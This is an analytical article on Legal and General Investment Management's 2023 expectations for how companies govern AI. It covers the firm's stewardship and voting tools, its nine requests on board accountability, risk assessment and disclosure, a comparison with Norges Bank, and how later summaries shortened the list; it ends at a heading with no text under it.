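# What Legal and General Investment Management expects of companies on AI governance

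## What is LGIM, and how can it influence the companies it invests in?

Legal and General Investment Management (LGIM) is the asset management business of Legal and General, a British insurance and pensions group founded in 1836. It manages about £1.2 trillion and is one of the largest investors in the world. In October 2023 it published a short list of what it expects of companies that make or use artificial intelligence (AI), covering board accountability, risk management and transparency. The list has no legal force, so any effect it has comes from LGIM's position as a large shareholder and from its stewardship, the industry's term for using dialogue, votes and public statements to influence how companies behave.

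### Name, clients and size

LGIM now mostly calls itself "L&G" in its documents. In June 2024 the group set out a plan to combine LGIM with a sister business, Legal and General Capital, in a single Asset Management division, and L&G (2025) recorded the change in its annual results. The legal entities still have the old name. L&G's *Sustainable investment through action*, a page for American clients, uses "L&G" to mean Legal & General Investment Management Ltd. and its affiliates in the United States, Hong Kong, Japan and Singapore. LGIM is still the more precise name, since "L&G" can also mean the whole insurance group.

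An asset manager invests other people's money for a fee. The clients keep the gains and bear the losses, but the manager usually casts the votes that come with the shares. According to a press release by L&G (2026), LGIM's clients are individual savers, members of pension schemes and institutions, and about 44% of the assets are international. Pensions dominate the UK assets. In its half-year results in August, L&G (2026) reported £236 billion in UK defined-contribution schemes, where a saver's pension depends on how the investments perform. LGIM also manages about 90% of the assets behind the annuities of its parent, L&G.

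LGIM's £1.2 trillion total overstates its voting power, because much of it is not in shares. L&G's *Climate and nature transition plan 2026* (2026) divides the total at the end of 2025 into £558 billion in index funds, £274 billion in "solutions" that help pension schemes cover their future payments, £172 billion in actively managed bond and cash funds, £122 billion in funds that mix asset types, and £71 billion in private markets such as property. Bonds, derivatives and buildings carry no vote at a company's annual meeting. Companies may still listen to a large lender, and LGIM talks to them as a creditor as well as a shareholder.

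LGIM's leadership has changed since the AI list appeared. In 2023, Michelle Scrimgeour was chief executive and Michael Marks ran stewardship. Eric Adler now heads the asset management business, and Emiel van den Heiligenberg is chief investment officer. L&G's *Climate and Nature Report 2025* lists Amelia Tan, who led responsible investment strategy in 2023, as head of responsible investment and stewardship.

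### Why LGIM cannot simply sell

An index fund holds the companies in a published index, generally in proportion to their size, and aims to match the index's return. Its manager therefore has little freedom to drop a company whose conduct it dislikes. If one company makes up 5% of an index and beats the rest by 20 percentage points in a year, a fund that left it out would trail the index by one percentage point, which is a lot for a product that clients buy to match the index. The companies that build the best-known AI systems are among the largest in the world's share indices, so leaving them out would make it especially hard for a fund to match its index.

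LGIM calls itself a "universal owner". *Active ownership* (2024), its annual report on stewardship during 2023, describes its holdings as "a £1.2 trillion slice of the global economy". The reasoning behind the term is roughly that an investor who owns a little of everything does not gain when one company profits by pushing costs onto others, because the losses turn up elsewhere in the same portfolio. Such an investor should therefore care about regulation and about standards across the whole market. LGIM's stewardship staff held over 230 policy meetings in 2023, mainly on nature and health.

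One weakness in this argument is that if LGIM persuades a company to manage a risk better, every other shareholder gains too, including rival index funds that spent nothing on the effort. Index managers compete hard on fees, so they have little incentive to pay for stewardship. LGIM does pay for some, and its stewardship team had 26 professionals at the end of 2023. But that year it voted on 148,794 resolutions at more than 15,580 meetings, or roughly 5,700 resolutions and 600 meetings per person. Nobody can study that many individually, so most votes have to follow rules the team wrote beforehand, and only a small minority of companies can get detailed conversations.

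### From published expectations to divestment

LGIM usually contacts a company's board chair first, and a typical engagement (its term for direct contact aimed at getting information or change) lasts 18 to 36 months. LGIM can escalate an engagement through a series of measures. They are described here in the order given in its report on 2023, but another list in the same report orders them differently, so they are better read as a set of options than as a fixed sequence.

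LGIM starts by publishing minimum expectations, which let companies find out what it wants without a meeting and give LGIM a standard to refer to later. The AI list is one set of these expectations. The most developed example is the Climate Impact Pledge, a programme in which LGIM rates more than 5,000 companies on about 80 data points, using a public traffic-light system.

LGIM's next step is a voting sanction, which is a vote against a director or another management proposal because the company falls short of a published standard. One example is its campaign on dual-class shares, which give some shareholders more votes than others. In 2022 LGIM wrote to over 160 American companies and warned that it would oppose the re-election of board chairs or other senior directors. In 2023 it did so at 265 companies. Mastercard contacted LGIM before its meeting to explain that its second class of shares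 carried no votes and made up less than 1% of the total, and LGIM dropped the sanction. The threat of a vote can at least prompt a company to provide information, but it is harder to establish whether it changes conduct. The number of companies facing a vote under the main, data-driven part of the climate programme fell by 46% in 2025, to 245. L&G counts this as improvement, though LGIM itself sets the standards and scores companies against them.

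Working with other investors makes up for the small size of any single holding. In October 2023, the Italian bank Mediobanca faced a close contest for seats on its board. LGIM recalled the shares it had lent out so that it could vote its entire stake. It backed the board's candidates, who won with 52.6%, and estimates that its shares contributed just under one percentage point of that.

LGIM's influence is also hard to separate from that of others pressing for the same change. When the insurer Aegon planned to move its legal home to Bermuda in 2023, LGIM objected to the loss of shareholder rights and met the chief executive twice. Aegon improved the terms the day after a discussion with LGIM. But the two main proxy advisers, firms that research resolutions and recommend how to vote, had also opposed the original plan, and either their pressure or LGIM's might have been enough.

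Pre-declaration means announcing a vote before the meeting, to put pressure on the company and inform other shareholders. LGIM has published such notices on its blog since 2021. One concerned Pearson, the education company, which wanted to raise its chief executive's bonus and share awards towards American levels while keeping a British-style pension contribution worth 16% of salary. LGIM had raised the pension issue privately in late 2022, without success. It then announced before the meeting that it would vote against both the pay policy and the director responsible for it. The policy passed, with 46.4% of votes against it, and Pearson then held further talks with its shareholders.

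LGIM can also file a shareholder proposal, a resolution that goes to the company's annual meeting, but it rarely does. In the 2023 season, three proposals it had co-filed came to a vote, while it voted on 3,713 shareholder proposals overall. Its influence through proposals comes mostly from supporting those that others file, and its record of doing so is fairly strong. ShareAction, a campaign group that rates asset managers, found that LGIM backed 92% of the environmental and social proposals in ShareAction's 2023 sample.

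Divestment, or selling the holding, is LGIM's last step. LGIM calls it "a blunt and often ineffective tool", and an investor who sells every share also gives up the vote. According to L&G's *Taking action*, a page for pension savers, the company trims a holding instead of selling it all if a full sale would distort the index or breach a preset limit on tracking error, the gap between a fund's performance and its benchmark. Divestment under the climate programme applies to selected funds worth £236 billion at the end of 2025, about a fifth of LGIM's assets, and 15 companies were on the list. LGIM's other main grounds for exclusion in its report on 2023 were controversial weapons, coal and oil sands, and persistent breaches of the United Nations Global Compact, a set of principles on corporate conduct. Poor AI governance was not among them. The realistic worst case for an AI company is therefore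 that LGIM publicly votes against a director or supports a critical shareholder proposal, while keeping most of its money invested.

### Who votes, and what outsiders can see

LGIM's stewardship team casts the votes and reports separately from the fund managers. Each member of the team covers a sector, so the person who talks to a company also handles the vote. Because most clients hold units in pooled funds, LGIM votes all the shares it has authority over the same way. The Royal Hospital for Neuro-disability's *Defined Benefit (DB) Implementation Statement for the year ended 30 September 2025* (2026) states that the trustee of the hospital's staff pension scheme delegates its voting rights to LGIM and accepts that LGIM will follow its own policies.

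LGIM sends its voting instructions through an electronic platform run by the proxy adviser Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS). It gives ISS a custom policy with its own voting rules, and can override those rules when a company supplies new information, as Mastercard did. In 2023, LGIM's votes differed from ISS's recommendations about 13% of the time. A small number of clients vote their own portion of a fund rather than leaving the vote to LGIM, and third parties vote any shares in Legal and General itself, to avoid a conflict of interest.

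LGIM publishes its votes a day after each meeting and gives a reason for every vote against management. The public record goes back to 2017, so anyone can check how LGIM has voted at a particular company since then. It opposes management fairly often. Hillingdon Council's *Responsible Investments Update* (2026), a paper for the London borough's pensions committee, reports that LGIM voted against 30% of 16,771 resolutions in the last quarter of 2025.

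LGIM's private talks with companies are much harder to check than its votes, and they can change what a vote means. At Shell's meeting in May 2025, LGIM opposed a shareholder proposal that asked the company to show how its plans for liquefied natural gas fitted its climate commitments. LGIM said Shell had promised better reporting during their talks, in an explanation reproduced by the Royal Hospital for Neuro-disability trustee. Without that explanation, the vote looks like a retreat. An outsider can check whether the reporting later improved, but has to take LGIM's word for how the promise came about.

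### Where AI fits

At the start of 2023 LGIM settled on six long-term themes for its stewardship work:

- climate, with the aim of limiting warming to 1.5°C
- nature, including the economic value of natural resources
- people, meaning how companies treat workers across their operations and supply chains
- health, chiefly threats to public health that could damage the wider economy
- governance, or the accountability of boards
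- digitisation, which aims at minimum standards for how companies manage digital risks

AI comes under digitisation, which LGIM's report on 2023 groups with governance.

The evidence on whether all six themes still stand in 2026 is slightly mixed, but digitisation probably remains one of them, with a low profile. Hillingdon Council listed all six in March 2026, including digitisation, but its wording matches LGIM's report from two years earlier, so it may have reused an old description. L&G's transition plan, also from March 2026, groups its stewardship under four headings: climate, nature, social resilience and corporate governance. That plan is about the environment, so there was no particular reason to mention AI in it, and digitisation could easily fall under corporate governance.

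AI was a small theme in LGIM's engagement from the beginning. In 2023 the stewardship team engaged with 2,050 companies, through 364 meetings or calls and 2,136 written contacts. LGIM reports engaging with four companies on AI that year (Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft), or about one in 500 of those it contacted. This ratio understates LGIM's attention to AI a little, since many of the written contacts came from mass mailings about climate, and a conversation with Microsoft should count for more than a form letter.

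L&G reported 4,399 engagements in 2024, of which 679 were meetings or calls. The total includes contacts by the investment teams as well as the stewardship team, so although it is higher than in 2023, the two years are not directly comparable. The four most common topics were climate change, which came up 3,174 times, human rights (440), capital management (245) and strategy (201). AI was not among them. If LGIM counts AI as a separate topic, it came up in at most 201 engagements, under 5% of the total, and quite possibly in far fewer.

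Counts like these may become less common. In Civil Society's *Jeannette Andrews* (2026), an interview supplied by a commercial partner, a director in LGIM's stewardship team describes a move from listing engagements and votes to reporting what changed as a result. For AI, that would be more useful, provided LGIM names the companies and the changes.

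## What does LGIM ask companies to do about AI?

LGIM asks companies for nine things, grouped under governance, risk management and transparency. Most concern who is responsible for AI and how a company examines its risks, and none sets a technical standard for an AI system. The list appears in "How we'll press for safe AI", a short article by John Hoeppner, who was then LGIM's head of US stewardship and sustainable investments. The list takes up less than a page of LGIM's *CIO autumn update* (2023), a document for professional clients that is mainly about what AI means for markets.

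### Why LGIM wants minimum standards

Hoeppner opens with the prospect of "cataclysmic risks for humanity", then describes his team as optimists. They expect AI to raise innovation, productivity and company value over the long term, but argue that investors must press companies and policymakers for baseline standards to secure those gains. Hoeppner lists risks to data privacy and security, regulatory compliance, operations and critical infrastructure, workforce transitions, intellectual property, reputations, and trust in the information environment. He also mentions ethical concerns about how people apply AI, but does not specify them.

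Hoeppner does not explain why companies would neglect these risks without pressure from investors. A company already has good reason to avoid a fine, a copyright suit or a damaged reputation, because these harm the company itself. The case for outside pressure is stronger when the harm falls on others, as when fabricated news erodes trust in all news. LGIM's "universal owner" argument would support Hoeppner's claim in such cases, but he does not use it here.

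LGIM presented the list as an early step. Governments were still drafting rules, and Hoeppner expected a cycle in which people would first define AI risks, then measure, assess and manage them. LGIM planned to join public consultations where practical and to help data providers collect usable information. It conceded that it would struggle at first to tell whether companies were meeting its expectations, because companies disclosed little and data providers were still working out what to measure. It hoped that being "clear and public" would prompt companies to act anyway.

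### Makers and users

LGIM divides companies into those that make AI systems and those that use them. It scrutinizes makers more closely because it expects them to have more AI-related liabilities, but the same nine items apply to both groups. LGIM also suggests that companies dedicate resources in proportion to their risk exposures and business models. A hospital group that uses AI to read scans might therefore need to do more than a small firm that makes a photo-editing tool.

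LGIM does not define the boundary between using AI and making it, so a bank that buys a model and retrains it on its own customers' records is hard to classify. Other investors make a similar distinction. Royal London Asset Management's *Sustainable and ethical AI investor expectations* separates the developers who build AI from the "deployers" who apply it, because their roles, risks and influence differ.

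Not every investor thinks makers deserve the most attention. *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), a survey of investor practice by the American shareholder campaign group Majority Action, quotes the asset manager Federated Hermes, which concentrates on companies that build AI into everyday business software. Federated Hermes argues that these companies design the interfaces and safeguards that determine how people use AI. LGIM's focus on makers is probably a sensible use of a small team, since the largest makers are also among its largest holdings, but it means LGIM may never contact a company that uses AI carelessly.

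Liability is also a narrow reason for the split. In August 2023, two months before LGIM, Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, published its own view of AI. In *Responsible artificial intelligence*, its chief executive, Tangen, and its governance chief, Smith Ihenacho, also place a particular responsibility on companies that develop or own AI systems. But they want a company's checks to be proportionate to the system's potential impacts, including harm to people outside the company. LGIM's "risk exposures" more naturally means risks to the company itself.

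### What the board has to do

LGIM asks each company to name a board member or committee accountable for AI risk oversight and strategy. A company could comply by adding AI to the written duties of its audit or risk committee, without creating a new committee or recruiting a technical expert. Shareholders would then know whom to question and, if necessary, whose re-election to oppose.

The board should also receive "business-specific" education on AI risks at least once a year, and LGIM suggests that it consider using outside experts to keep up to date. A general lecture on AI would not be enough. A retailer's directors, for example, should learn how its own pricing and recruitment tools could go wrong. Once a year is the only number in the list, and it is a low minimum given that LGIM tells clients in the same document that the pace of change in AI should continue to surprise.

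Carine Smith Ihenacho of Norges Bank told Reuters that directors as a group should be able to state the company's AI policy, whether it is high risk or low risk, and where customers encounter AI (Cyprus Mail, *Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway's wealth fund says*, 2024). She does not think a board needs an AI expert. Whether directors can answer these questions is a reasonable test of whether LGIM's annual session has worked.

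### Assessing risks and repairing harm

LGIM asks for product safety risk assessments "across the business cycle", including on human rights. By this it almost certainly means the life of a product from design to withdrawal, not the economic cycle of booms and recessions, and Majority Action reads it that way. The assessments should look both upstream and downstream, with data and clients given as examples. Upstream, a company would check where its training data came from and whether it had the right to use them. Downstream, it would check who is buying the system and what for, since face recognition, for example, carries different risks when police use it to search a crowd than when it unlocks a phone.

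LGIM says companies exposed to high-risk systems "should consider" third-party assessments to supplement their own. This wording is weak because a board could consider an outside assessment, decide against it, and still comply.

LGIM also asks companies to identify their high-risk AI systems or inputs and describe what they are doing, or plan to do, to reduce the risk. To do this properly, a company would need an inventory of all the AI it uses, including AI inside software it has bought. An input, such as a store of medical records, can be high-risk in its own right. LGIM's requests for third-party assessment, risk reduction and outside input all depend on the term "high-risk", but LGIM never defines it, so a company can avoid all three by defining it narrowly enough. LGIM could have referred to the EU's AI Act, still a draft in October 2023, which ties the label largely to a list of uses.

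For high-risk systems, LGIM wants companies to build trust by seeking input from third-party groups and civil society. For example, a lender could show a planned credit-scoring tool to debt charities before launching it. LGIM does not ask companies to publish this input or act on it. The shorter version of the list in LGIM's *Active ownership report 2023* omits this item.

LGIM asks companies to provide "reasonable paths to give feedback or seek remediation" if an AI system causes harm. Because of the "or", a complaints form might be enough. An effective remedy would need more, such as a staff member with the authority to reverse a decision and a deadline for doing so.

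### What LGIM means by "explainable"

LGIM expects AI systems to be explainable, by which it means that "the board and relevant business functions can describe inputs, processes and outputs". For example, if a company uses a system to screen job applications, its board and personnel department should be able to describe what information goes in, how the system scores it, what happens to the score, and what comes out. LGIM says a company needs this baseline understanding to keep assessing risks and to build trust.

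AI researchers usually use "explanation" in a more demanding sense, to mean tracing which internal computations produced a particular answer. A large neural network computes its output using billions of numerical settings that it acquired in training rather than from a programmer, and even its developers can trace those computations only in part. LGIM's word "processes" could in theory cover such tracing, but directors could not meet that standard, so LGIM very probably means the process around the model: its purpose, its data, its checks and the people who act on its results.

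The looser definition is useful. A board that asks for a description of inputs might discover that a tool bought for British customers was trained on American data. The stricter standard would rule out large language models, which an investor as optimistic about AI as LGIM wouldn't want. But a company can satisfy LGIM's definition with a model whose reasoning nobody understands, and the description may be wrong. The item also concerns understanding inside the company, so it doesn't require the company to explain a decision to a rejected job applicant.

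Tangen and Smith Ihenacho ask for more on this point. They want companies to be able to explain how their AI systems were designed, trained and tested, and how those systems align with human values and intent. They also want stakeholders to be able to understand a system's accuracy and reliability, and auditors or regulators to get enough information to verify them. A company that buys its AI would need the seller's help to meet this standard. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho acknowledge that explainability gets harder as models become more complex.

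### What companies should disclose

LGIM asks companies to disclose their governance policies and risk processes "on a regular basis", but doesn't say how often. It doesn't ask for results, so a company could comply without publishing any safety tests, failures or complaints.

LGIM also asks companies to make clear to customers or civil society when they use AI in their services. A bank could do this with a notice at the start of a chat. The wording does not obviously protect employees or other non-customers affected by AI, such as job applicants whose applications a machine has sorted. Norges Bank includes anyone who interacts with AI or is affected by it, and also says companies should tell people how AI contributed to outcomes that affect them.

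### Human rights and fairness

Human rights appear in the list only as part of the product safety assessment, and fairness has no item of its own. In her foreword to the same document, Sonja Laud, then LGIM's chief investment officer, names transparency, accountability and bias as sources of risk to which LGIM is "particularly attuned". LGIM asks companies for transparency and accountability but makes no request about bias.

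A company that takes the human rights assessment seriously should still look for bias, because freedom from discrimination is a human right. LGIM's separate human rights policy supports this reading, as it includes discrimination and equal treatment, data protection, customer privacy and access to remedy among the human rights topics most relevant to business (LGIM, 2023). In the policy, LGIM expects companies not to take part in or benefit from abuses through the "use or design of products/services". LGIM also goes further on remedy there than in its AI list, asking companies to show that their remedies work in practice.

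This connection is an inference, however, because the policy never mentions AI, although it was published in December 2023, two months after the AI list. It does name digitisation as a theme that may overlap with human rights. It proposed closer engagement from 2024 with renewable energy, extraction and labour-intensive manufacturing, and it included information technology in the last group because of working conditions in supply chains. LGIM's *Global corporate governance and responsible investment principles* (2024) is even less relevant, since its human rights section concerns workers. Customers whom a biased AI system treats unfairly therefore have to rely on a general policy that LGIM has not linked to AI.

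### An invented example

Suppose a company makes a language model and sells it to an insurer. The insurer uses the model to read home insurance claims and recommend quick payment or an investigation, and its staff nearly always follow the recommendation. The table shows one reasonable way for each company to apply the list.

| LGIM's item | The maker | The insurer | Could an outsider verify it from public documents? |
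|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable board member or committee | Gives a committee charge of AI strategy and risk | Adds AI to its risk committee's duties | Yes, in the annual report or committee terms |
| Annual board education | Briefs directors on misuse and model failures | Briefs directors on errors in claims decisions | Partly: that it happened, but not what directors learned |
| Product safety assessment, including human rights | Checks its data, tests the model and vets buyers | Tests the tool on old claims and compares groups of claimants | Only if the company publishes the assessment |
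| Explainability | Directors can describe the training data, the model's operation and its typical outputs | Directors and claims managers can describe what goes in, how staff use the recommendation and what comes out | No |
| High-risk systems and mitigation | Lists dangerous uses and its safeguards | Decides whether the claims tool is high-risk | Partly: a published list may be incomplete |
| Outside input | Consults security researchers and civil liberties groups | Consults consumer and disability groups | Partly: if the company or the groups report it |
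| Feedback or remedy | Offers a channel for reporting harmful outputs | Lets claimants appeal to a person | Partly: that the route exists, but not that it works |
| Regular disclosure | Publishes its policies and risk processes | Does the same | Yes |
| Telling people about AI use | Tells users of its own chatbot that it is a machine | Puts a notice on the claims form | Partly: a notice is visible, an unannounced use is not |

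Suppose the tool sends 12% of claims in fluent English for investigation and 24% of claims with second-language errors, although fraud is equally common in both groups. The insurer's directors could describe the tool accurately, and the insurer could publish its policies, tell claimants about the AI and offer appeals, without noticing this difference. The human rights assessment is the item most likely to expose the problem, but only if someone decides to compare these two groups. LGIM would scrutinise the tool's maker more than the insurer, although the insurer makes the decision that hurts claimants.

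Outsiders can fully verify only two of the nine items from public documents, and both concern formal arrangements. Many companies do not yet disclose even basic information. Sodali & Co's *Investor Expectations and Company Disclosures on Governance of AI* (2026), a governance consultancy's review, covered the 30 largest FTSE-listed companies. It found that about two-thirds said a board committee was involved and 13 mentioned AI training for the board, but only four discussed directors' AI skills. Roughly six in ten said they had an AI policy, but few gave enough detail for an investor to judge it.

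### How Norges Bank's view compares

Tangen and Smith Ihenacho name several protections that LGIM leaves out or only implies. They want risk management to safeguard privacy, security and non-discrimination, and to ensure effective human oversight and control. They ask companies to evaluate a system's limitations and what would happen if it failed, and to guard against misinformation and deception. They want additional controls on systems that could pose particularly severe risks. They also recommend diverse teams and data to limit harmful bias, and particular care for vulnerable people, including children.

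The difference is perhaps clearest on audits. Norges Bank believes AI systems, guidelines and risk processes should be independently verified and regularly audited. LGIM asks only companies exposed to high-risk systems to consider an outside assessment. In the insurance example, an auditor with access to the claims data would have had a fair chance of finding the gap between the two groups.

LGIM's list is more specific about boards than Norges Bank's. Norges Bank holds the whole board accountable and wants expertise in proportion to risk, but it sets no timetable for training and does not ask for a named director or committee. An investor could check LGIM's two governance requests with a couple of questions, but would need a long conversation to check for "effective human oversight".

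Majority Action prints the two texts side by side, but its summary of what they share overstates what LGIM asks for. The summary includes independent audits and attention to discrimination and misinformation, which come from Norges Bank. It also explains "high-risk" with Norges Bank's phrase about particularly severe risks, a definition LGIM did not give. The same survey quotes the voting policy of Railpen, a British pension manager, which uses almost the same three headings as LGIM and a similar proportionality rule. Railpen's policy covers the subjects missing from LGIM's text, namely discrimination, misinformation and job losses, in one sentence.

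### What the list leaves out, and the case for keeping it short

The largest omission concerns the "cataclysmic risks" that Hoeppner begins with. LGIM does not ask makers to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which are levels of ability, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, at which a developer would add safeguards or stop. Norges Bank sets no such thresholds either, though its call for additional controls comes closer. LGIM also does not ask makers to report serious incidents or protect their models from theft. It names workforce transitions as a risk but asks companies for nothing specific about job losses.

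There is still a good case for a short, general list. LGIM invests in thousands of companies, and a rule precise enough for a model developer would be irrelevant to a supermarket. Directors can understand all nine items without technical training. General requests also go out of date more slowly than technical ones, and in 2023 there were few agreed measures that LGIM could have cited. Companies also hear from many other investors. Sodali & Co found that 26 of 65 major investment managers now publish explicit expectations on AI governance, and long, conflicting lists from all of them would mostly create paperwork. LGIM's requests are simple enough that Legal & General's *Governance*, a web page for pension savers, summarises them in one sentence.

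These arguments are much stronger for users than for makers. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and LGIM already planned to give makers more attention, so making a few extra requests of them would have taken little extra work. LGIM could also have defined "high-risk" and added the word "discrimination" without making the list noticeably longer.

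## When were the expectations published, and how have they changed?

LGIM published the AI list in October 2023 and repeated it in April 2024 with one item missing. Later versions are even shorter, and none clearly adds a request. LGIM's global governance policy, which guides its votes, had no heading for AI in its 2024 edition. Searches in late 2026 found no newer edition of the policy or the AI list, but LGIM may have published either.

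### From "technology" to AI

On 25 April 2023, in a press release about its stewardship during 2022, LGIM (2023) named technology as one of six "super themes" for that year's shareholder meetings. The release does not mention AI, although ChatGPT had been public for nearly five months. LGIM announced no deadline or numerical test for technology, though it already had them for several other subjects. For example, it wanted companies to disclose a living wage strategy by 2025, and warned that it would vote against the annual reports of those that didn't.

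The AI list followed six months later. By then LGIM was calling the theme "digitisation", which probably made no practical difference.

LGIM ran the article on its blog as well as in the *CIO autumn update*, so company directors could read it too. According to the update's legal notice, the views in it are LGIM's on the date of publication, and LGIM has no obligation to update them. Such notices are routine in investment documents, but this one means that a company reading the list today cannot tell whether LGIM still expects everything on it.

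### The two versions of April 2024

On 25 April 2024, LGIM published its annual report on stewardship during 2023, together with a press release. Both restate the AI expectations in different words. The table compares these restatements with the original and with a later summary on a Legal & General web page.

| | October 2023 list | April 2024 report | April 2024 press release | Later web summary |
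|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Makers and users | Makers and users | "Technology companies" | "Companies" |
| Who is accountable | Board member or committee | Same | Board member | "Board accountabilities" |
| Board education | Business-specific, at least once a year | Same | Yes, with no frequency | No |
| Safety assessment | Yes, including human rights | Same | Yes, without human rights | "Internal and external assessments" |
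| Third-party assessment | To consider, if exposed to high-risk systems | Same | No | As above, with no condition |
| Explainability | Yes, with a definition | Same | Yes, with no definition | No |
| High-risk systems | Identify them and describe mitigation | Same | Identify them | "Risk mitigation" |
| Input from third-party groups and civil society | Yes | No | No | No |
| Feedback or remedy | Yes | Yes | No | No |
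| Disclosure of policies and processes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Telling people about AI use | Customers or civil society | Same | Consumers or civil society | Unclear |
| Resources in proportion to risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Warning of escalation | Yes | Not in the AI chapter | No | No |

The annual report reproduces eight of the nine items word for word. It omits the request to seek input on high-risk systems from third-party groups and civil society. LGIM seems to have shortened the list for brevity, since it introduces it with "can be summarised as follows", refers readers to the October document for more, and fits the whole digitisation chapter on one page. LGIM's *Active ownership 2023 short report* also links to the original article.

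LGIM probably dropped this item to shorten the list, but it may have meant to withdraw the request. It kept every other item in full, including the sub-points, so it must have chosen to cut this one, apparently because it thought the item was the easiest to spare. Withdrawing the request would be the largest change of substance in any of the later versions. A company following the shorter list would hear from outsiders only if it chose to commission a third-party assessment, or when people complained about harm that had already happened.

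LGIM also left out the line about dedicating resources in proportion to risk and the warning that it would escalate if companies fell short. Neither omission is significant. The same report describes an escalation process that covers all of LGIM's stewardship themes, so a separate warning for AI was unnecessary.

The tone changed more than the requests did. In October, Hoeppner wrote of "cataclysmic risks for humanity" and a "generation-defining issue". In the April report's AI chapter, LGIM said it concentrates on "the governance aspects of AI", chiefly risk management and transparency. This describes the requests more accurately and suggests that LGIM had no immediate plans to add any about catastrophic risks.

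The press release is much looser, describing the list as LGIM's expectations of "technology companies when it comes to the use of AI" (LGIM, 2024). Taken literally, this would exempt a bank or a hospital group. LGIM almost certainly didn't mean that, since the report it published the same day covers both makers and users of AI. But more people read press releases than page 83 of a long report, and a retailer's board could reasonably have concluded that the list did not apply to it.

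The release also shortens "board member or committee" to "board member", but LGIM introduces the items in the release with "such as", so it was giving examples. Otherwise the shorter wording would usually be stricter, because shareholders can more easily hold one named director responsible than a whole committee. The use of examples probably also explains the missing references to human rights and remedy. The phrase "needing to demonstrate" is harder to explain, because it implies that companies must prove they have these procedures, whereas the original asks them to disclose only their governance policies and risk processes.

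### The later web summary

Legal & General's page on governance for pension savers has no date, but it gives voting figures for the whole of 2024, so the company must have written or updated it in 2025 or later. It refers to the 2023 list as "our initial expectations". "Initial" is more likely to mean "first" than to imply that a revised set exists. The page mentions no revision, and its two opening sentences on AI are almost identical to those in the April 2024 report, which the writer was probably condensing.

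The same caution applies to "internal and external assessments". The summary is too short to include conditions, and LGIM would be unlikely to announce a tougher standard for companies on a page written for savers. If LGIM did now expect an outside assessment from every company, and not only from those exposed to high-risk systems, it would have moved much closer to Norges Bank's position.

### Is AI in LGIM's voting policies?

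A voting policy matters more to a company than an article does, because it sets out in advance when LGIM will withhold support from a director. LGIM's *North America Corporate Governance and Responsible Investment Policy* (2024), for example, commits it to voting against an audit committee chair who lacks financial expertise or has been on the board for 15 years or more, so a company can check whether its own chair is at risk. The policy also announces future rules, such as opposing votes from 2025 at companies in the Russell 1000, an index of large American companies, that have no ethnic minority director. The AI list contains no such voting rules. LGIM promised in 2023 to "escalate our engagement", but did not specify which director it would oppose, from what date or for which failing.

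LGIM's *Global corporate governance and responsible investment policy* (2024), labelled "principles" in its page headers, has no section on AI, though it would be the obvious place for such a rule. LGIM issued this edition in February 2024, four months after the AI list. The policy has headings for climate, nature, health and people, and most of the rest concerns governance, so digitisation is the only one of the six themes without a clear place in the contents. The nearest heading is cybersecurity, in the chapter on audit and risk. AI may come up in passing there or elsewhere.

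The regional policies are similar. LGIM's *UK Corporate governance and responsible investing policy* (2024) lists the same four sustainability themes, again without digitisation. The North American policy, dated May 2024, matters most for AI because the largest AI developers are American. In that policy's passage on additional board committees, LGIM says companies commonly set up technology committees, among others, but it doesn't ask companies to have one or mention AI there.

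Some general rules in the global policy support the AI list. LGIM expects companies to publish the role, membership and activities of every board committee, so a company that makes a committee responsible for AI should disclose this. It wants directors to keep their knowledge of social and reputational risks up to date, and it favours advisory committees where a board needs outside expertise. It also usually holds the board chair accountable when a company falls short of LGIM's "key policies to protect our planet and to safeguard society". LGIM could probably use this rule to justify a vote over AI, but a company would struggle to predict one because LGIM has not said whether the AI list is a key policy.

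LGIM is not unusual in this. Majority Action found that none of the 25 largest American asset managers, and none of the 25 largest American public pension funds, explicitly mention AI in their voting policies. It discusses LGIM's list as a set of standalone expectations, separately from the few voting policies that do cover AI:

- The San Francisco Employees' Retirement System generally won't base votes on AI oversight unless there has been a material incident. It may oppose directors if poor oversight of AI has materially harmed shareholders.
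- The Vermont Pension Investment Commission may review the election of the responsible directors case by case, also after material harm to shareholders.
- Railpen will consider opposing the responsible director if a company misses its expectations and there is evidence of both "egregious social impact" and inadequate governance.

All three investors act only after something goes wrong, so a similar clause in LGIM's policy would produce few votes, at least at first. It would still be an improvement, because companies would know what could trigger a vote and who would face it.

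LGIM may already have added one. It says it regularly updates its global policy, so 2025 or 2026 editions very likely exist, but searches turn up none for the global, UK or North American policy.

### Have the expectations evolved?

LGIM wrote in October 2023 that its AI expectations "will evolve over time", and repeated this in April 2024. The versions published so far show no clear sign that they have. Some items have disappeared from the summaries, but LGIM has not publicly explained any of the differences.

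LGIM's AI expectations could develop as its policies on other subjects have. LGIM began engaging with companies on the ethnic diversity of boards in 2020. It first voted against a company over the issue in 2022, then extended its engagement to smaller companies and set 2025 as the start of the Russell 1000 rule. LGIM also announced new climate expectations for mining, power, and oil and gas companies in the press release that summarised the AI list, with votes against board chairs to follow that season. If LGIM had moved as quickly on AI as it did on ethnic diversity, it would have had a voting rule on AI by about the autumn of 2025.

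AI governance is harder to assess than board membership. Anyone can look up a company's directors, but judging its risk assessments takes information that few companies publish, as LGIM acknowledged from the start. That doesn't explain why LGIM has no rule on the first item on its list, which is whether a company has named a board member or committee responsible for AI. This is nearly as easy to check as who the directors are, and LGIM could have started with it.

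The main gap in the evidence is LGIM's annual stewardship report on 2024, which is the most likely place for a revised list. Legal & General refers savers to this report, so it exists, but searches found neither it nor one on 2025. Failing to find them is only weak evidence that the list is unchanged, because the move from the LGIM name to L&G has left documents spread over several websites.

Majority Action's survey of February 2026 is better evidence. It was meant to describe investors' current approaches to AI, and for LGIM it quotes the October 2023 list, including the civil society item that LGIM had dropped from its summaries. Majority Action accessed the document that month, so LGIM still had it online more than two years after publication. However, Majority Action may have missed a newer version, and LGIM could have left the old one online without reaffirming it.

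More recent statements do not make clear whether the expectations have changed. In the Civil Society interview of May 2026, Jeannette Andrews of LGIM's stewardship team gave climate change, biodiversity loss and antibiotic resistance as examples of risks to whole portfolios. She did not mention AI, but the interview was for charities and covered stewardship in general, so the omission is weak evidence of a change. For now, a company that wants to meet LGIM's expectations should work from the October 2023 list, which is the fullest version, and ask LGIM whether it has changed.

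## How does LGIM apply the expectations in engagement and voting?

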